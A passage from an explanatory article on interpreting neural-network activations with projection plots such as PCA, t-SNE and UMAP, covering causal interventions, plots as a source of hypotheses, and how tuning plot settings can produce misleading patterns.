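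The researchers then changed the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B so that the day in the question took another day's position on the circle. The models' answers tended to shift to match. This is good evidence that the models use the circle for such questions, although it doesn't show that they use it whenever a text mentions a weekday. Gurnee and colleagues later used the same kind of intervention to confirm a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the work on line breaks described in the previous section.

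### Plots as a source of hypotheses

Both cases fit a common defence of activation plots, which is that they help researchers think of hypotheses to test with other methods. A plot used this way gives the analyst a starting point for inspecting 512 dimensions, and it doesn't need to be accurate to do that. If it suggests ten ideas and eight turn out to be wrong, the analyst has lost the time spent testing those eight and may have made two discoveries.

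Even critics of these plots often accept this use. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data, but warns that it easily misleads people who don't understand how it works. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends that researchers use experiments to validate anything they find in UMAP plots.

This defence is convincing when analysts run the tests afterwards, but they often don't. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) looked at biology, chemistry, physics and business, where PCA is much more common than t-SNE or UMAP. Researchers in these fields frequently used plots to confirm ideas as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to biased or spurious interpretations.

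Once a plot is published, its author also has little control over how others read it. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes a UMAP plot from a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The plot coloured points by the volunteers' self-reported race, and the points seemed to form clearly defined clusters. Critics objected that the figure falsely implied that race is biologically determined. The paper attributes the sharp clusters to UMAP and notes that the figure did not show how uncertain the clusters were.

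Testing can rule out a false idea that a plot suggested, but it can't help if a plot hides a pattern and nobody thinks to look for it. Someone who looked only at the first two principal components of the network with an easy and a hard feature would have had no reason to investigate the hard one. Analysts can reduce this risk by also training classifiers for concepts that the plots don't show.

### Choosing the picture one hopes for

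A plot is weaker evidence when the analyst has tried many others. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use projections. Eight had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get plots that were easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated clusters. Four said they changed settings without understanding the effect. Three chose UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to criticise anything else.

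Suppose a misleading pattern that supports the analyst's hypothesis appears in 5% of plots. With five perplexities and four random starts for each, the analyst can draw 20 plots. If these were independent, the chance of seeing the pattern at least once would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The real probability is likely lower, because plots of the same data resemble each other, but trying more settings can only raise it. Dimension weights offer far more choices. An analyst who adjusts the weight sliders until the teapots separate from the mugs has shown that some weights separate them, but the same may be true of an arbitrary grouping.

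An analyst sometimes has to adjust the settings, because poor settings can break up a real cluster. Van der Hoorn and colleagues recommend using class labels to find settings whose neighbour graph matches the expected groups as closely as the data allow. But if an analyst chooses settings because they separate the classes, the separation in the plot is not independent evidence for those classes.

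Jeon and colleagues propose, with some reluctance, that software should choose the projection and its settings for a stated task, so that an analyst cannot choose whichever plot looks best. They acknowledge that users might rely on the software without learning how projections work. The software's selection criterion also matters, because a program that maximised the visible separation of classes would automate the same bias.

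An analyst can avoid much of the problem by choosing the settings before colouring the points, or by choosing them on half of the images and testing the resulting hypothesis on the other half. If the analyst also reports how many settings and weights they tried, readers can judge how easily the picture could have arisen by chance.

An analyst can also hide the real plot among 19 copies with shuffled colours and ask a colleague who hasn't seen it to pick the most organised one. If the colours have nothing to do with the positions, the colleague has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot. If the analyst used the class labels to choose the settings or weights, they must repeat that selection for each shuffled copy, or the comparison will favour the real plot. A correct choice is evidence that the classes are related to the positions on the plot, but the analyst still has to test the claim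 about the network in the full space.
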